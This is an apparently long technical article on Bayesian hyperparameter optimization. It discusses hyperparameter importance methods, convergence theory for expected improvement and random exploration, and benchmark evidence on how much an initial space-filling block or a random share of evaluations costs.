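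Some analysts test the forest before they use it. *Hyperparameter Importance of Quantum Neural Networks Across Small Datasets* (2022) cross-validated each forest and discarded those that predicted poorly. When the record is concentrated, however, most of the held-out results come from the same narrow region as the training results, so a forest can predict them very well and still be wrong about x1 = 0.

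### Importance among the best configurations

PED-ANOVA, the method of Watanabe and colleagues, needs no predictions of performance. It compares how a setting is distributed among the best configurations, say the top tenth, with how it is distributed in a reference group. If 90% of the best configurations have a high value and only half of the reference group do, the setting evidently helps a configuration reach the top tenth. If both groups have the same distribution, it doesn't. The size of the difference is the *Pearson divergence* that gives the method its name:

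D = average over the reference group of (p/q − 1)²

Here p is the share of the best configurations that have a given value, and q is the share of the reference group that have it. If a setting's two values have shares of 90% and 10% among the best configurations and 50% each in the reference group, D is 0.64. Watanabe and colleagues proved that D, multiplied by the same factor for every setting, equals the variance functional ANOVA would assign to the setting if performance were recorded only as in or out of the top group.

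The reference group can be points spread evenly over the whole space or the search record itself, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose that setting A affects the result and setting B does not, but the search soon settled on high values of both.

| Setting and record | High values in the record | High values in the best tenth | D against an even spread | D against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
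| A, random record | 50% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| A, search record | 85% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| B, search record | 85% | 85% | 0.49 | 0 |

When the reference group is an even spread, B looks almost as important as A, only because the search kept choosing high values for B. Using the search record as the reference group removes this error, but it also removes nearly all of A's importance, because the search had already moved most of its evaluations to high values of A. Watanabe and colleagues recommend comparison with the record for Bayesian optimization, and describe the result as importance during the search, not importance in general. In this example, neither reference group gives the right answer for both settings.

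Sample size also limits these explanations. In a benchmark with 12 settings, the PED-ANOVA percentages began to settle at about 10,000 evaluations, but those of ordinary functional ANOVA had not settled by then. A search record of 200 evaluations has 20 configurations in its top tenth and two in its top hundredth.

### Settings that exist only under some choices

Many search spaces include a choice that determines which other settings exist. If the program can choose between a neural network and a decision tree, the number of layers matters only for the network. PED-ANOVA assumes a fixed list of settings, and simple adaptations of it wrongly assign part of the choice's importance to the settings that depend on it.

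*Conditional PED-ANOVA* avoids this by comparing the distributions separately within each branch. In one test, a switch c decides whether the loss equals x, which lies between −5 and −2, or y, which lies between 2 and 5. With 1,000 evenly spread configurations, c is the most important setting for reaching the better half, and x is the most important for reaching the top tenth. The importance of y for the top tenth is close to zero, which is correct because no configuration that uses y gets there. The original method, applied only to the configurations in which a given setting was active, gave x and y almost equal importance. Conditional PED-ANOVA's results also held up reasonably well with only 100 configurations, though the test problems had just three settings.

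The researchers repeated the test with configurations chosen by a common form of Bayesian optimization. The importance of c now peaked at the top 90% of the record instead of the top 50%, presumably because about 90% of the evaluations were in the better branch. They consider this shift desirable, since importance should reflect how the configurations were sampled. But an engineer who wants to know about the system can reach different conclusions about the same switch depending on which optimizer chose the configurations. If a record of 200 evaluations were divided in the same way, only about 20 would be in the worse branch.

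### HyperSHAP

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) treats settings as players in a cooperative game and divides the change in performance among them. Each setting receives its *Shapley value*, its average contribution over all the orders in which the settings could be changed. For the two interchangeable components in the previous section, whichever comes first gets credit for the whole drop in error from 40% to 10%. Each therefore receives 15 points on average, instead of the zero that ablation gave it.

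The *Ablation* game compares a winner with a default configuration. It needs a result for every mixture of the two, but no particular spread of evaluations over the space. With 10 settings there are 1,024 mixtures. The team in the running case would have to use its surrogate model to predict the results for nearly all of them, and a search record contains few configurations that are half default and half winner.

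The *Sensitivity* game measures how much performance varies when a group of settings varies, as functional ANOVA does, and requires the analyst to specify a region and distribution. The *Tunability* game measures how much the best attainable performance improves when only that group is tuned and the rest stay at their defaults. Wever and colleagues compare the two on an example with two settings, each of which adds one point at its best value and nothing otherwise. The first has two possible values and the second has, say, ten. Sensitivity is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because a random choice rarely picks the best of ten values. Tunability is 1 for both. If the default is already the best configuration, tunability drops to zero and sensitivity stays the same.

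Tunability can reveal an alternative that isn't apparent from the winning configuration alone. For a language model benchmark, the initial learning rate accounted for most of the improvement in the Ablation game. In the Tunability game, the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum were equally important and had a negative interaction. Tuning momentum instead would have achieved a similar improvement. But calculating tunability requires the best configuration for every group of settings, which means either a separate search for each group or a surrogate model that is accurate far from the winning configuration.

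Wever and colleagues also examined how such a model develops during a search of about 6,000 evaluations. After 1% and 5% of the budget, or 60 and 300 evaluations, it had captured the most important settings but not their interactions, which took far longer to emerge. A record of 200 evaluations falls between those two points.

Their *Optimizer Bias* game tests the search program. For each group of settings, it takes the performance of the optimizer under study and subtracts the best performance that any of several optimizers achieved. A perfect optimizer would score zero for every group. The researchers tested the game on two deliberately flawed optimizers. The first tuned each setting separately, and the game showed small effects for single settings but clear interactions. The second could not change weight decay, the most important setting on that dataset, and the game showed a large loss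 for that setting. A single search record doesn't allow this comparison, because it contains only one optimizer's results and lacks whatever that optimizer missed.

### Should an explanation cover the bad configurations?

All this assumes that an engineer cares about the parts of the space that the search avoided. A serious objection is that most configurations in a large space are bad, so an importance figure for the whole space mainly reflects differences among configurations that nobody would use.

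A few configurations with very high error can distort a variance-based estimate of importance. If 1% of configurations have an error of 90% and the rest average 10% with a standard deviation of 1 point, that 1% accounts for over 98% of the variance. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) reports that a few combinations of settings produced very high errors, which made each individual setting look unimportant. The researchers obtained a better estimate for the region with reasonable performance by analysing only the best configurations.

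Watanabe and colleagues found a similar distortion in their benchmark of neural network configurations. On one image dataset, ordinary functional ANOVA attributed 65% of the importance to one of the six operations inside the network and almost none to data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. But that operation's values were spread almost evenly among the top 1% of configurations. PED-ANOVA, applied to the importance of each choice for getting from the top 10% to the top 1%, attributed 5.5% to the operation and 28% to data augmentation.

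The objection is right for someone deciding what to tune next. But in the same benchmark, analysing only good configurations hides how much the network's width matters. Width had an importance of 60% for reaching the top 10%, but only 9% for getting from there to the top 1%, because nearly all the configurations in both groups had the largest width. If an engineer shrank the network because of the 9% figure, the resulting configuration would probably fall outside the top 10%. Watanabe and colleagues therefore advise removing a setting only if its importance is low both in the whole space and among the best configurations.

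Questions about failure are one of three kinds that need data from the poorly performing region of the search space. If settings could change by accident, an operator needs to know about the combinations that spoiled the analysis in the tabular benchmarks. An analysis of the best configurations leaves these out by design. Ablation has a similar gap. *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* (2024) notes that the method includes no information about regions far from the default and tuned values.

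The good region may lie elsewhere on a new task. The learning rate had an importance of 4% for the step from the top 10% to the top 1% on the first image dataset, but 13% and 14% on two others. A team that knew only the 4% figure might fix the learning rate before moving to one of the others.

Engineers also ask why the search rejected an alternative. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* includes a benchmark with a choice of six learning algorithms. With random settings, a nearest-neighbour method averaged 59% accuracy and a random forest 78%. With the best settings found, they reached 81% and 82%. The nearest-neighbour method was therefore nearly as good as the random forest but much harder to tune. A search that tried it a few times would drop it, and the search record would make it look far worse than the random forest.

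So the choice of region should depend on the question. The engineer in the first section, who might let x1 drift to 0.3, is asking about a configuration that there was good reason to avoid during the search. The objection to whole-space importance does not apply to that question.

### What an engineer can answer from 200 search evaluations

| Question | Is the search record enough? | New evaluations needed |
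|---|---|---|
| Which settings separated the best configurations from the others the search tried? | Roughly, with 20 in the top tenth | None |
| What would a small change to the winner do? | Usually, if the effect is larger than the noise | A few repeats if it is not |
| What if one setting had a value the search abandoned early? | No | One at that value, with the rest as in the winner |
| Was a rejected alternative bad, or badly tuned? | Rarely | A short search within that alternative |
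| Which settings matter over the whole space, and which cause failures? | No, apart from what the initial block shows | A spread-out block |
| Did the optimizer overlook something? | No | Searches with other optimizers |

Some of these gaps take few evaluations to fill after the search, if the engineer knows the question by then and can still run the system. The third row needs only one evaluation if noise is small. A spread-out block needs more, but even a block too small to estimate importance can test the surrogate model outside the region the search sampled most. Suppose the team evaluates 10 random configurations and compares the results with the model's 95% prediction intervals. If the intervals are right, three or more results will fall outside them only about 1% of the time. Three misses would therefore be good reason to distrust any plot or importance figure calculated from that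 model for the whole space.

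## Mathematical results on what a reserve costs

If a team reserves 40 of its 200 evaluations, the search has 160 left to find a good configuration. The rate at which simple regret falls as evaluations accumulate determines how much worse that configuration will be than one found with all 200. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved the main theorems on this rate for searches without noise.

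### The best rate in the worst case

Bull assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the settings. The smoothness v is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the loss, and a second number limits how strongly the loss varies overall. Software for Bayesian optimization often assumes v = 2.5. Among all the loss functions that meet these conditions, Bull considers the one on which a given strategy does worst. For the best possible strategy, simple regret on that function after n evaluations is proportional to

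n^(−v/d)

where d is the number of settings. With v = 2.5 and 10 settings, the exponent is −1/4, so halving the regret takes 16 times as many evaluations. With two settings the exponent is −5/4, and 1.74 times as many are enough.

No strategy can beat this rate, because n evaluations can miss a dip in a smooth function. Suppose the loss is zero everywhere except in one of 2n small cells, where it dips below zero. After n evaluations, at least half the cells are unvisited, and until an evaluation lands in the dip, every result is zero and doesn't show which unvisited cell contains it. So for any strategy, there is a position where it misses the dip at least half the time. The sides of the cells are proportional to n^(−1/d), so the deepest dip that the smoothness condition allows in a cell is proportional to n^(−v/d).

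A simple strategy reaches this rate. The program chooses n evenly spread configurations in advance, evaluates them, fits a smooth surrogate model and reports the configuration with the lowest predicted loss. If every prediction is within δ of the true loss, the reported configuration is at most 2δ worse than the best one, and with evenly spread points δ shrinks as n^(−v/d). So if a team used its whole budget on a space-filling design, its worst-case error would be within a constant factor of the best possible. Bull still calls this a poor method on average, because the results don't affect which configurations the program tries.

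### What is proved about expected improvement

The guarantee for expected improvement is weaker. Bull proved that it comes close to the best rate for v up to 1, but the proof gives only n^(−1/d) for smoother functions. With 10 settings and v = 2.5, that is n^(−0.1) instead of the best rate of n^(−0.25), so halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many evaluations instead of 16 times. The search may do better than the bound. A faster rate would follow if the evaluations were evenly spread around the region of interest, but Bull could not tell whether expected improvement spreads them that way by itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of Noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, proved the same rates for loss functions drawn at random from the surrogate model's own assumptions, so the gap for smoother functions remained.

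These guarantees also require the surrogate model's parameters to be fixed in advance. In practice, the program estimates them from the results, and Bull proved that with the usual estimates the search may never find the optimum.

The problem comes from estimating the parameter for the overall scale of variation. The usual estimate is a measure of how much the results have varied so far, divided by n. Because that measure has an upper limit, the estimate shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the model greatly understates the uncertainty in its predictions. Suppose the loss is 0 over most of the space and 1 on a plateau with a narrow dip to −1 inside it. After a few poor results on the plateau, the model gives an even smaller chance of a new best there than in the region where the loss is 0, which contains nothing better. From some point on, the program never returns to the plateau, so it misses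 the dip and reports a loss of 0 forever.

Bull describes such functions as reasonable to optimize. One remedy is to leave out the division by n, which restores the guarantee that holds for fixed parameters.

### A random share as insurance

The other remedy is to reserve a share of the search for random picks. At each step, the program picks a configuration at random with a fixed probability, and otherwise follows expected improvement. Bull proved that, for any fixed probability between 0 and 1, this brings the worst-case rate back to n^(−v/d), apart from logarithmic factors. The result also holds when the parameters are estimated in the usual way, a case in which expected improvement alone might never converge.

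The proof has three steps. First, the random points leave no large gaps in the space. Second, with data throughout the space, the surrogate model has little uncertainty anywhere. Third, the program uses its next non-random evaluation on the configuration with the highest expected improvement, so the expected improvement at the true optimum cannot be higher. If that evaluation hardly improves on the best result so far, and uncertainty is small, then the optimum cannot be much better than that result either.

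The logarithmic factors arise partly because random points clump. Random sampling needs about 520 points on average to put at least one in each of 100 equal cells, whereas an evenly spread design needs 100. A reserve that follows a Sobol' sequence would avoid this part of the penalty.

The theorem does not hold if every evaluation is random and the program simply reports the best one. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the bottom. The nearest of n random points is typically a distance proportional to n^(−1/d) away, so its regret is proportional to n^(−2/d), which shrinks more slowly than n^(−2.5/d). To do better, the program has to use its model to estimate where the bottom is.

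For a budget of 200, the theorem supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. With a random share of a fifth, the proof relies on only five random points among the first 100 evaluations and at least one non-random evaluation among the next 100. Five points in a ten-dimensional space give a very loose bound. The theorem also covers only random evaluations whose results go into the surrogate model, so it gives no guarantee for a reserve saved for the end.

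### The price of a reserve that teaches the search nothing

For a reserve that gives the search no help at all, the rate leads to a simple estimate of the price. Suppose simple regret after n evaluations is C·n^(−v/d) for some constant C. If the team reserves a share e of the budget, the search has (1 − e)n evaluations, and its regret is

C·((1 − e)n)^(−v/d) = C·n^(−v/d) × (1 − e)^(−v/d)

The reserve therefore multiplies regret by (1 − e)^(−v/d), whatever the budget. With v = 2.5, the increases are as follows.

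| Share reserved | 2 settings | 5 settings | 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 12% | 6% |
| 50% | 138% | 41% | 19% |

In the running case, which has 10 settings and reserves a fifth of the budget, regret would rise by about 6%. If the best configuration from 200 evaluations were 1 percentage point short of the optimum, the best from 160 would be 1.06 points short.

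Reserving evaluations sacrifices less search progress as the number of settings grows, because each additional evaluation reduces the regret less. When halving the regret takes 16 times as many evaluations, the last 40 out of 200 reduce it very little, so the team loses little by using them for something else.

A reserve raises regret even less when results are noisy, for the same reason. Wang and colleagues proved that with noisy results, the regret bound for expected improvement shrinks roughly as n^(−v/(2v + d)). If regret itself shrank at this slower rate, reserving a fifth of the budget would raise it by 8% with two settings and by 4% with 10.

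These percentages all compare rates. Bull's theorem places the worst-case regret between two multiples of n^(−v/d), so the drop from 160 to 200 evaluations could be steeper or flatter than the formula gives. With 10 settings, 200 evaluations are also too few for the rate to mean much. Splitting each setting's range in half gives 1,024 combinations, enough for 512 evaluations to miss a dip in one of them. With four parts per range, the matching number is more than half a million evaluations. The 6% is best read as "probably small", and the 32% for two settings is somewhat more trustworthy as a worst-case figure.

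### Why the loss can be larger on ordinary problems

Intelligent search is useless on the worst-case function because results elsewhere give no information about the dip. Every evaluation is a blind guess, so having 40 fewer hardly matters. On most real systems, a good result is evidence that better ones are nearby, and a search that follows this evidence improves much faster than n^(−v/d). A search that improves faster also loses proportionally more when it has fewer evaluations.

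When a search converges quickly, a reserve can raise the final regret by a large percentage but a small absolute amount. If a search has found the valley that contains the optimum and halves its regret every 20 evaluations, losing 40 evaluations leaves it with four times the regret, an increase of 300% instead of 6%. But if the regret started at 10 percentage points and always halved at this pace, it would be 0.04 points after 160 evaluations and 0.01 after 200. Few teams would notice the difference, and nobody could measure it if repeated runs differ by 1 point.

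A reserve does the most harm when the search is still looking for the right valley. A search that would have found that valley at evaluation 180 gains nothing from it if it stops at 160. Bull suggests that the time a search takes to find such a valley may be a more relevant measure than any convergence rate, and objects that worst-case rates make naive methods look too successful. Theorems that assume a few well-behaved valleys give much faster rates, but those rates apply only after the search has reached the right valley.

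The reserved evaluations may also be the ones that find the valley, though 40 random evaluations have only about a one in three chance of hitting a valley that fills 1% of the space. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm from lost evaluations depends on the problem, and benchmark experiments are a better guide than worst-case theorems.

### Searching with random points alone

Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2023), in *Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, showed that a search can do without an acquisition function. They first proved that the worst-case prediction error of a surrogate model fitted to n random points shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. Without noise, this rate is n^(−v/d), the same as in Bull's theorem. Choosing each point where the model is most uncertain, a common method that takes much more computation, achieves no better rate.

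The REDS algorithm works in rounds. In the first round, it evaluates random configurations from the whole space and fits a surrogate model, which gives an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each configuration's loss. It then discards every configuration whose optimistic estimate is worse than the lowest pessimistic estimate, because such a configuration cannot be the best. The next round repeats this with twice as many random configurations from the remaining region, and so on.

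Salgia and colleagues proved that, without noise, the cumulative regret of REDS over n evaluations grows roughly as n^(1 − v/d) when v is smaller than d. With v = 2.5 and d = 10 settings, cumulative regret grows roughly as n^(3/4), so average regret per evaluation falls roughly as n^(−1/4). If v is larger than d, cumulative regret grows only as a power of log n. These results settled an open problem about the lowest achievable cumulative regret in searches without noise. The proof requires a large enough first round, a known limit on how strongly the loss varies, and good regions that are not too oddly shaped.

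In tests on three standard functions with two, four and six settings, using 1,000 noisy evaluations per run, REDS had cumulative regret comparable to that of two other algorithms with optimal guarantees. On the function with six settings, it took 1.2 seconds of computing, compared with 19 and 120 for the others, but this difference is irrelevant if each evaluation takes hours. The tests did not include expected improvement.

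The more useful property for an engineer who wants an explanation is that every round is an even random sample of a known region, so the engineer can compute importance figures for the whole space from the first round and for a smaller region from each later one. The first round is in effect a reserve, and in the tests it had 50 or 100 evaluations, 5% or 10% of the budget. With a budget of 200 evaluations and a first round of 25, the rounds would have 25, 50, 100 and 25 evaluations, and only the first 25 would cover the whole space.

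### Low cumulative regret limits the final choice

In an offline search, where only simple regret matters, keeping cumulative regret low helps a program find the best configuration to some extent. If the program finally picks one of its n evaluations at random, its expected simple regret is its cumulative regret divided by n. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that very low cumulative regret also prevents simple regret from falling quickly.

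Their theorem concerns a fixed list of at least three options, each of which succeeds or fails with its own unknown probability. Let R(n) be the order of cumulative regret that a strategy guarantees after n trials. Then for at least one ordering of the options on the list, its expected simple regret is at least

(Δ/2)·exp(−D·R(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up, and D is a constant that depends on the options. The condition about the ordering is there to exclude strategies that always pick, say, the first option and happen to be right. The smaller R(n) is, the higher this floor.

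The reason is that early bad luck can go uncorrected. Suppose the best option succeeds 30% of the time. If a strategy tries it five times, there is a 17% chance that all five trials fail. A strategy that avoids poor-looking options to keep its cumulative regret low will then rarely try it again. If the strategy instead tries every option 50 times, whatever the early results, the chance that the best one never succeeds is about 2 in 100 million.

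The lowest possible cumulative regret grows as log n, and the simple regret of a strategy that achieves this rate falls at best as a power of n. If a strategy tries all options equally often, its cumulative regret grows in proportion to n, but its simple regret falls exponentially.

Bubeck and colleagues stress that this argument for spreading evaluations evenly applies only when n is large. With 20 options and 200 trials, an even split gives each option 10 trials. Their upper bound on the probability that an option 10 percentage points worse than the best looks best is then 90%, which is too high to be useful. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 6,000 trials. At moderate n, they found that strategies designed for low cumulative regret can also end with lower simple regret than an even split.

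The theorem does not apply directly to the running case, which has infinitely many configurations and 200 evaluations. The theorem also depends on noise. Without noise, a single evaluation reveals an option's true value, so there are no unlucky results to correct.

### The trade-off in live systems

In a live system, cumulative regret is a real cost. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, mention a Netflix experiment with prepaid cards that adaptively assigned about 125,000 visitors over two months. Visitors who get the inferior version may cost the company revenue, but the company needs them to measure how much worse that version is.

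A small example shows the terms of the exchange. Suppose one version of a web page persuades 50% of visitors to sign up and another persuades 40%. If 100 visitors see the worse version, the company loses 10 sign-ups on average, and its estimate of the 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 400 visitors, it loses 40 sign-ups and the standard error is about 2.5 points. Halving the error costs four times the regret. In general, m trials of an option that is worse by Δ cause a regret of mΔ and leave an error of about σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The product

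error × √(cumulative regret) = σ√Δ

does not depend on the number of trials.

In *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) proved that no strategy can avoid this trade-off in the worst case, because the product of the estimation error and the square root of cumulative regret stays above some constant. Their argument compares two systems that differ slightly in one option. Only trials of that option can provide evidence of which system is the true one, and if it is the worse option, each such trial adds to the regret. They call a strategy *Pareto optimal* if no other strategy reduces either the error or the regret without increasing the other, and they showed that these are exactly the strategies for which the product stays constant, apart from logarithmic factors.

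In simulations reported in the *Online Appendix for "Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design"*, Simchi-Levi and Wang found that assigning options purely at random gave the most precise estimates, but regret grew in proportion to the number of trials. A standard algorithm for low cumulative regret had the least regret but no guarantee of statistical power. Their own algorithm falls between these extremes because it keeps trying options it has already ruled out, with a probability that shrinks over time.

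*Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) extends this to systems in which each trial uses a combination of components, which is closer to choosing a configuration. When only the total result is visible, the program picks a combination uniformly at random in trial t with probability 1/(2t^a), and otherwise follows a low-regret algorithm. The exponent a, between 0 and 1/2, controls how quickly the random share shrinks. The last two columns of the table omit constants and logarithms.

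| a | Random trials among the first 400 | Cumulative regret grows as | Estimation error shrinks as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | n | n^(−1/2) |
| 1/4 | 59 | n^(3/4) | n^(−3/8) |
| 1/2 | 19 | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/4) |

At a = 1/2, about 19 of 400 trials are random, and nine of those fall within the first 100. All three rows are Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine which is best, and the choice depends on how much a precise estimate matters. Values of a above 1/2 generally make no sense in this setting, because fewer random trials would make the estimates worse while the low-regret algorithm would still have a regret bound of order √n.

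Xie and colleagues also found that observing each component's result separately makes the estimates more precise at about the same regret. A team that logs only one overall score per trial therefore gets less precise estimates from the same reserve.

Choosing a point on this trade-off requires deciding how much error matters relative to regret. If the company in the example has 400 visitors and counts the standard error and the average regret per visitor equally, their sum is smallest when 100 visitors see the worse version. The error is then 5 points and the average regret 2.5 points. With eight times as many visitors (3,200), the best number is only four times as large (400). The worse version's share falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the sum of error and regret halves. The sum falls as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of visitors. Lin and colleagues obtain the same rate for their joint measure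 of error and regret. Two of their three policies use an explicit formula to mix an existing low-regret algorithm with trials chosen for estimation. The third recalculates the best allocation as results come in. It generally did best in their simulations but takes more computing.

In a live system, permanently reserving a fifth of the trials adds regret in proportion to the number of trials, so there is a good case for letting the share shrink. In an offline search, poor results from the reserved trials harm nobody, and under Bull's rate a fixed fifth raises the final regret by the same percentage whatever the budget.

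## Benchmark experiments with an initial block or a random share

Benchmark experiments directly measure how much a search with 200 evaluations loses by spreading some of them over the space. Researchers run the same search many times on test problems and change only the number of evaluations spread this way. Bull's theorem on random shares gives little idea of the size of this loss.

### Initial blocks from 10% to 100% of the budget

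In *Initial Design Strategies and their Effects on Sequential Model-Based Optimization*, Bossek, Doerr and Kerschke (2020) combined 24 standard test functions, in versions with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 settings, with budgets of 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 evaluations to make 720 problems. On each problem, they tried spending 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the budget on an initial block and the rest on Bayesian optimization with expected improvement. The block was a random sample, a Latin hypercube, a Sobol' sequence or a Halton sequence.

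The team planned 576,000 runs, and about 556,000 finished. Most of the failures came from searches with a small initial block and a large budget. Once such a search settles on one spot, its evaluations lie so close together that the software has trouble fitting the surrogate model. At least 99.8% of runs finished at budgets up to 128, but only 85% finished at 512, so the comparison is less reliable at that budget.

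For each problem, Bossek and colleagues divided the median simple regret of each combination of block size and design by the lowest median among the 40 combinations. This ratio usually rose with block size, whatever the budget and the number of settings. A Halton block of 10% had the lowest median ratio overall. In the running case that would be 20 evaluations, half the planned reserve. Ten percent was the smallest block they tried, so the best size for the search may be smaller.

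This contradicts the common rule of thumb of starting with 10 evaluations per setting. With 10 settings and a budget of 200, the rule would put half the budget into the initial block. In *The Impact of Initial Designs on the Performance of MATSuMoTo*, Brockhoff, Bischl and Wagner had already tested blocks of different sizes on the same 24 functions, using another optimizer and a budget of 50 evaluations per setting. With 10 settings, their Latin hypercubes had 22, 44 or 220 points out of 500. They concluded that large blocks seem to hurt performance, and saw no clear advantage of Latin hypercubes over random points.

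The type of design mattered little to Bossek and colleagues' searches too, and the differences disappeared as the number of settings grew. A team that also wants an explanation can therefore choose the design that best supports one. The Halton block's narrow lead is no reason to prefer it with 10 settings, because an unscrambled Halton sequence covers the last two settings badly. Chance may also have inflated its number of first places, since each Halton median comes from five runs and each of the others from 25.

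Very small blocks may be an exception. *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (2017) reports that in a 12-dimensional test with a budget of four evaluations, a random start gave a higher loss than a Latin hypercube on six of seven functions, once by a factor of 2.1. None of these experiments included an orthogonal design, so they don't show what a search loses by starting with 24 Plackett-Burman evaluations at the extremes of every range.

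### Functions on which a large block did no harm

Small blocks had their clearest advantage on the first 14 functions. Most of these have a single valley or settings that act separately, and a surrogate model learns such shapes quickly. The other 10 functions have many local optima, and on eight of them block size made little difference.

One of the eight functions has five settings. With a budget of 128 evaluations, the best point in a Halton block of 64 or more points had a regret of slightly over 3. When the block used 60% of the budget, Bayesian optimization had 51 evaluations left, but only one run in five improved on the block's best point. When the block used 80% or more, no run did. Reserving part of the budget doesn't worsen the result on a function like this, but only because the search gains so little from its evaluations.

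A large initial block can also do best by luck. On a function with two settings and a budget of 128, a Halton block of 39 points contained one with a regret of 24.9, and the next 89 evaluations, all chosen by expected improvement, never beat it. The best median regret with any other type of block was 58.6. A plain Halton sequence is always the same, so every run that used a Halton block of this size started with that point. Of all 800 runs on this problem, 126 reached a regret below 24.9, and those runs did not share a block size.

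Each of the 40 combinations, including those that put the whole budget into the block, was the best on at least one of the 720 problems. Some of these wins are bound to be due to chance, because so many results were close. But the last evaluations of a long search can add little. On one function, four separate searches of 128 evaluations typically ended with about half the regret of a single search of 512.

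### One evaluation in ten at random

A program can also spread the reserved evaluations throughout the search. In *Greed is Good*, De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2021) tested this with 250 evaluations per search on 10 functions with 1 to 10 settings, a pipe design and two robot tasks. Their program normally evaluates the configuration with the best predicted performance, ignoring uncertainty, but has a 10% chance of evaluating a random configuration from the whole space instead. They ran each method 51 times and gave all methods the same initial points, two per setting.

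The table gives the median regret, except for the pipe, where it gives the pressure loss of the best shape found. Lower is better in every row.

| Problem | Settings | Expected improvement | Best prediction only | Best prediction with 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dip beside a broad valley | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | under 0.00001 |
| "Cosines" function | 2 | under 0.00001 | 0.41 | under 0.00001 |
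| "Branin" function | 2 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
| One robot pushing an object | 4 | 0.19 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Two robots pushing objects | 8 | 2.52 | 2.89 | 2.49 |
| Pipe shape | 10 | 0.0842 | 0.0840 | 0.0849 |

The mixture with 10% random points generally did at least as well as expected improvement. On two functions with 10 settings, its median regret on a logarithmic scale was 5.13 instead of 7.15 and 1.61 instead of 2.34. The random points may not explain this difference, because only one of the two methods takes uncertainty into account. The last two columns of the table give a fairer comparison, since they differ only in the random share. Using a tenth of the evaluations for random points did no clear harm in any row, and in the first two rows it freed searches that had got stuck. The function in the first row has a flat stretch with a narrow dip in it, much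 like the trap that Bull described, and more than half the searches with random points found the dip.

De Ath and colleagues also tried other random shares. Shares above 10% did not really improve results overall, though they helped in a few cases where the surrogate model was misleading. On the functions with 10 settings, the size of the share hardly mattered as long as the surrogate model was fitted to the logarithm of the results. The researchers think that with so many settings the model is too inaccurate to guide the search well, so even choosing the configuration with the best prediction is partly random. In the running case, little would be lost by giving up some of these model-chosen evaluations.

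The number of spread-out points also comes close to the planned reserve. With 10 settings, each search began with a Latin hypercube of 20 points and then drew about 23 of its remaining 230 evaluations at random. About 43 evaluations, or 17% of the budget, were therefore spread across the space.

Reserving too much of the budget for space-filling worsens the results. When the team spent all 250 evaluations on a Latin hypercube, the median regret on a function with six settings was 0.34, compared with 0.001 for expected improvement. For the pipe, 250 random shapes gave a pressure loss of 0.0958, about 14% higher than the loss with expected improvement.

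Some kinds of exploration would not serve as a reserve. De Ath and colleagues' second version picks its exploratory points from configurations with a good balance of predicted performance and uncertainty. It did slightly better overall, but its points depend on the surrogate model and do not cover the space evenly. *Epsilon-Greedy Thompson Sampling to Bayesian Optimization* (Do, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2024) proposes a method with the same limitation, because its exploratory steps minimize a random function drawn from the model.

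### Tuning tasks with about 200 evaluations

The experiments in *mlr3mbo* come closest to the running case. The developers tuned their optimizer on two sets of machine learning tasks, repeating every search 30 times. The first set had eight tasks with 5, 7 or 14 numeric settings and budgets of 190 to 250 evaluations. The second had 14 tasks with up to 38 settings, sometimes including non-numeric ones, and budgets of up to 347 evaluations.

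They scored each search against random search. A score of 0 means it did as well as random search with the same budget, and 1 means it did as well as random search with a million evaluations. A loss of 0.05 is a twentieth of what random search gains by increasing its budget from about 200 evaluations to a million.

The developers began with a simple version of the optimizer, which used expected improvement and an initial block of 25%. It scored 0.76 on the numeric tasks and 0.34 on the mixed ones. They then changed one option at a time, keeping the best change at each step, until no change helped. The final versions used a block of 5% and scored 1.19 and 0.82. For both the starting and final versions, the developers measured the effect of changing a single option. The table shows how much the score fell with a larger block or with random evaluations in between.

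| Change | Numeric tasks, first version | Numeric tasks, final version | Mixed tasks, first version | Mixed tasks, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block of 25% instead of 5% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Every fourth evaluation after the block random | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Every second evaluation after the block random | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Many of these losses are barely larger than the noise. The standard deviation of the final score was 0.01 on the numeric tasks and 0.02 on the mixed ones. In the final numeric version, a block of 10% lost 0.03 while a block of 25% lost only 0.01, which only noise would explain. The final versions had also been chosen through a contest on these same tasks, so their scores are probably a little too high and the losses in those columns a little exaggerated. For the numeric tasks, the developers conclude that neither the size nor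 the type of the initial block has a substantial effect.

Other options mattered far more. In the final numeric version, fitting the surrogate model to the raw results instead of their logarithms lost 0.21, and maximizing the acquisition function with a method that takes little compute lost 0.29. A team worried about how much its reserve hurts performance would do better to check these options first.

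The developers still chose 5% as the default, partly because searches with a small block have better results early on, which matters if someone may stop the search before the budget runs out. In a comparison with other programs, one version of SMAC started its model-guided search later because it had a larger initial block. It caught up soon after the halfway point, and its final results on the numeric tasks did not differ significantly from those of *mlr3mbo*.

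Changing one option at a time can miss interactions here too, as the developers acknowledge. A likely example in the table is that making every second evaluation random lost 0.17 in the first numeric version but only 0.04 in the final one. This may be partly because the first version used a quarter of its budget on the initial block, which left only about 38% for guided evaluations, compared with 48% in the final version.

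### Price without purchase

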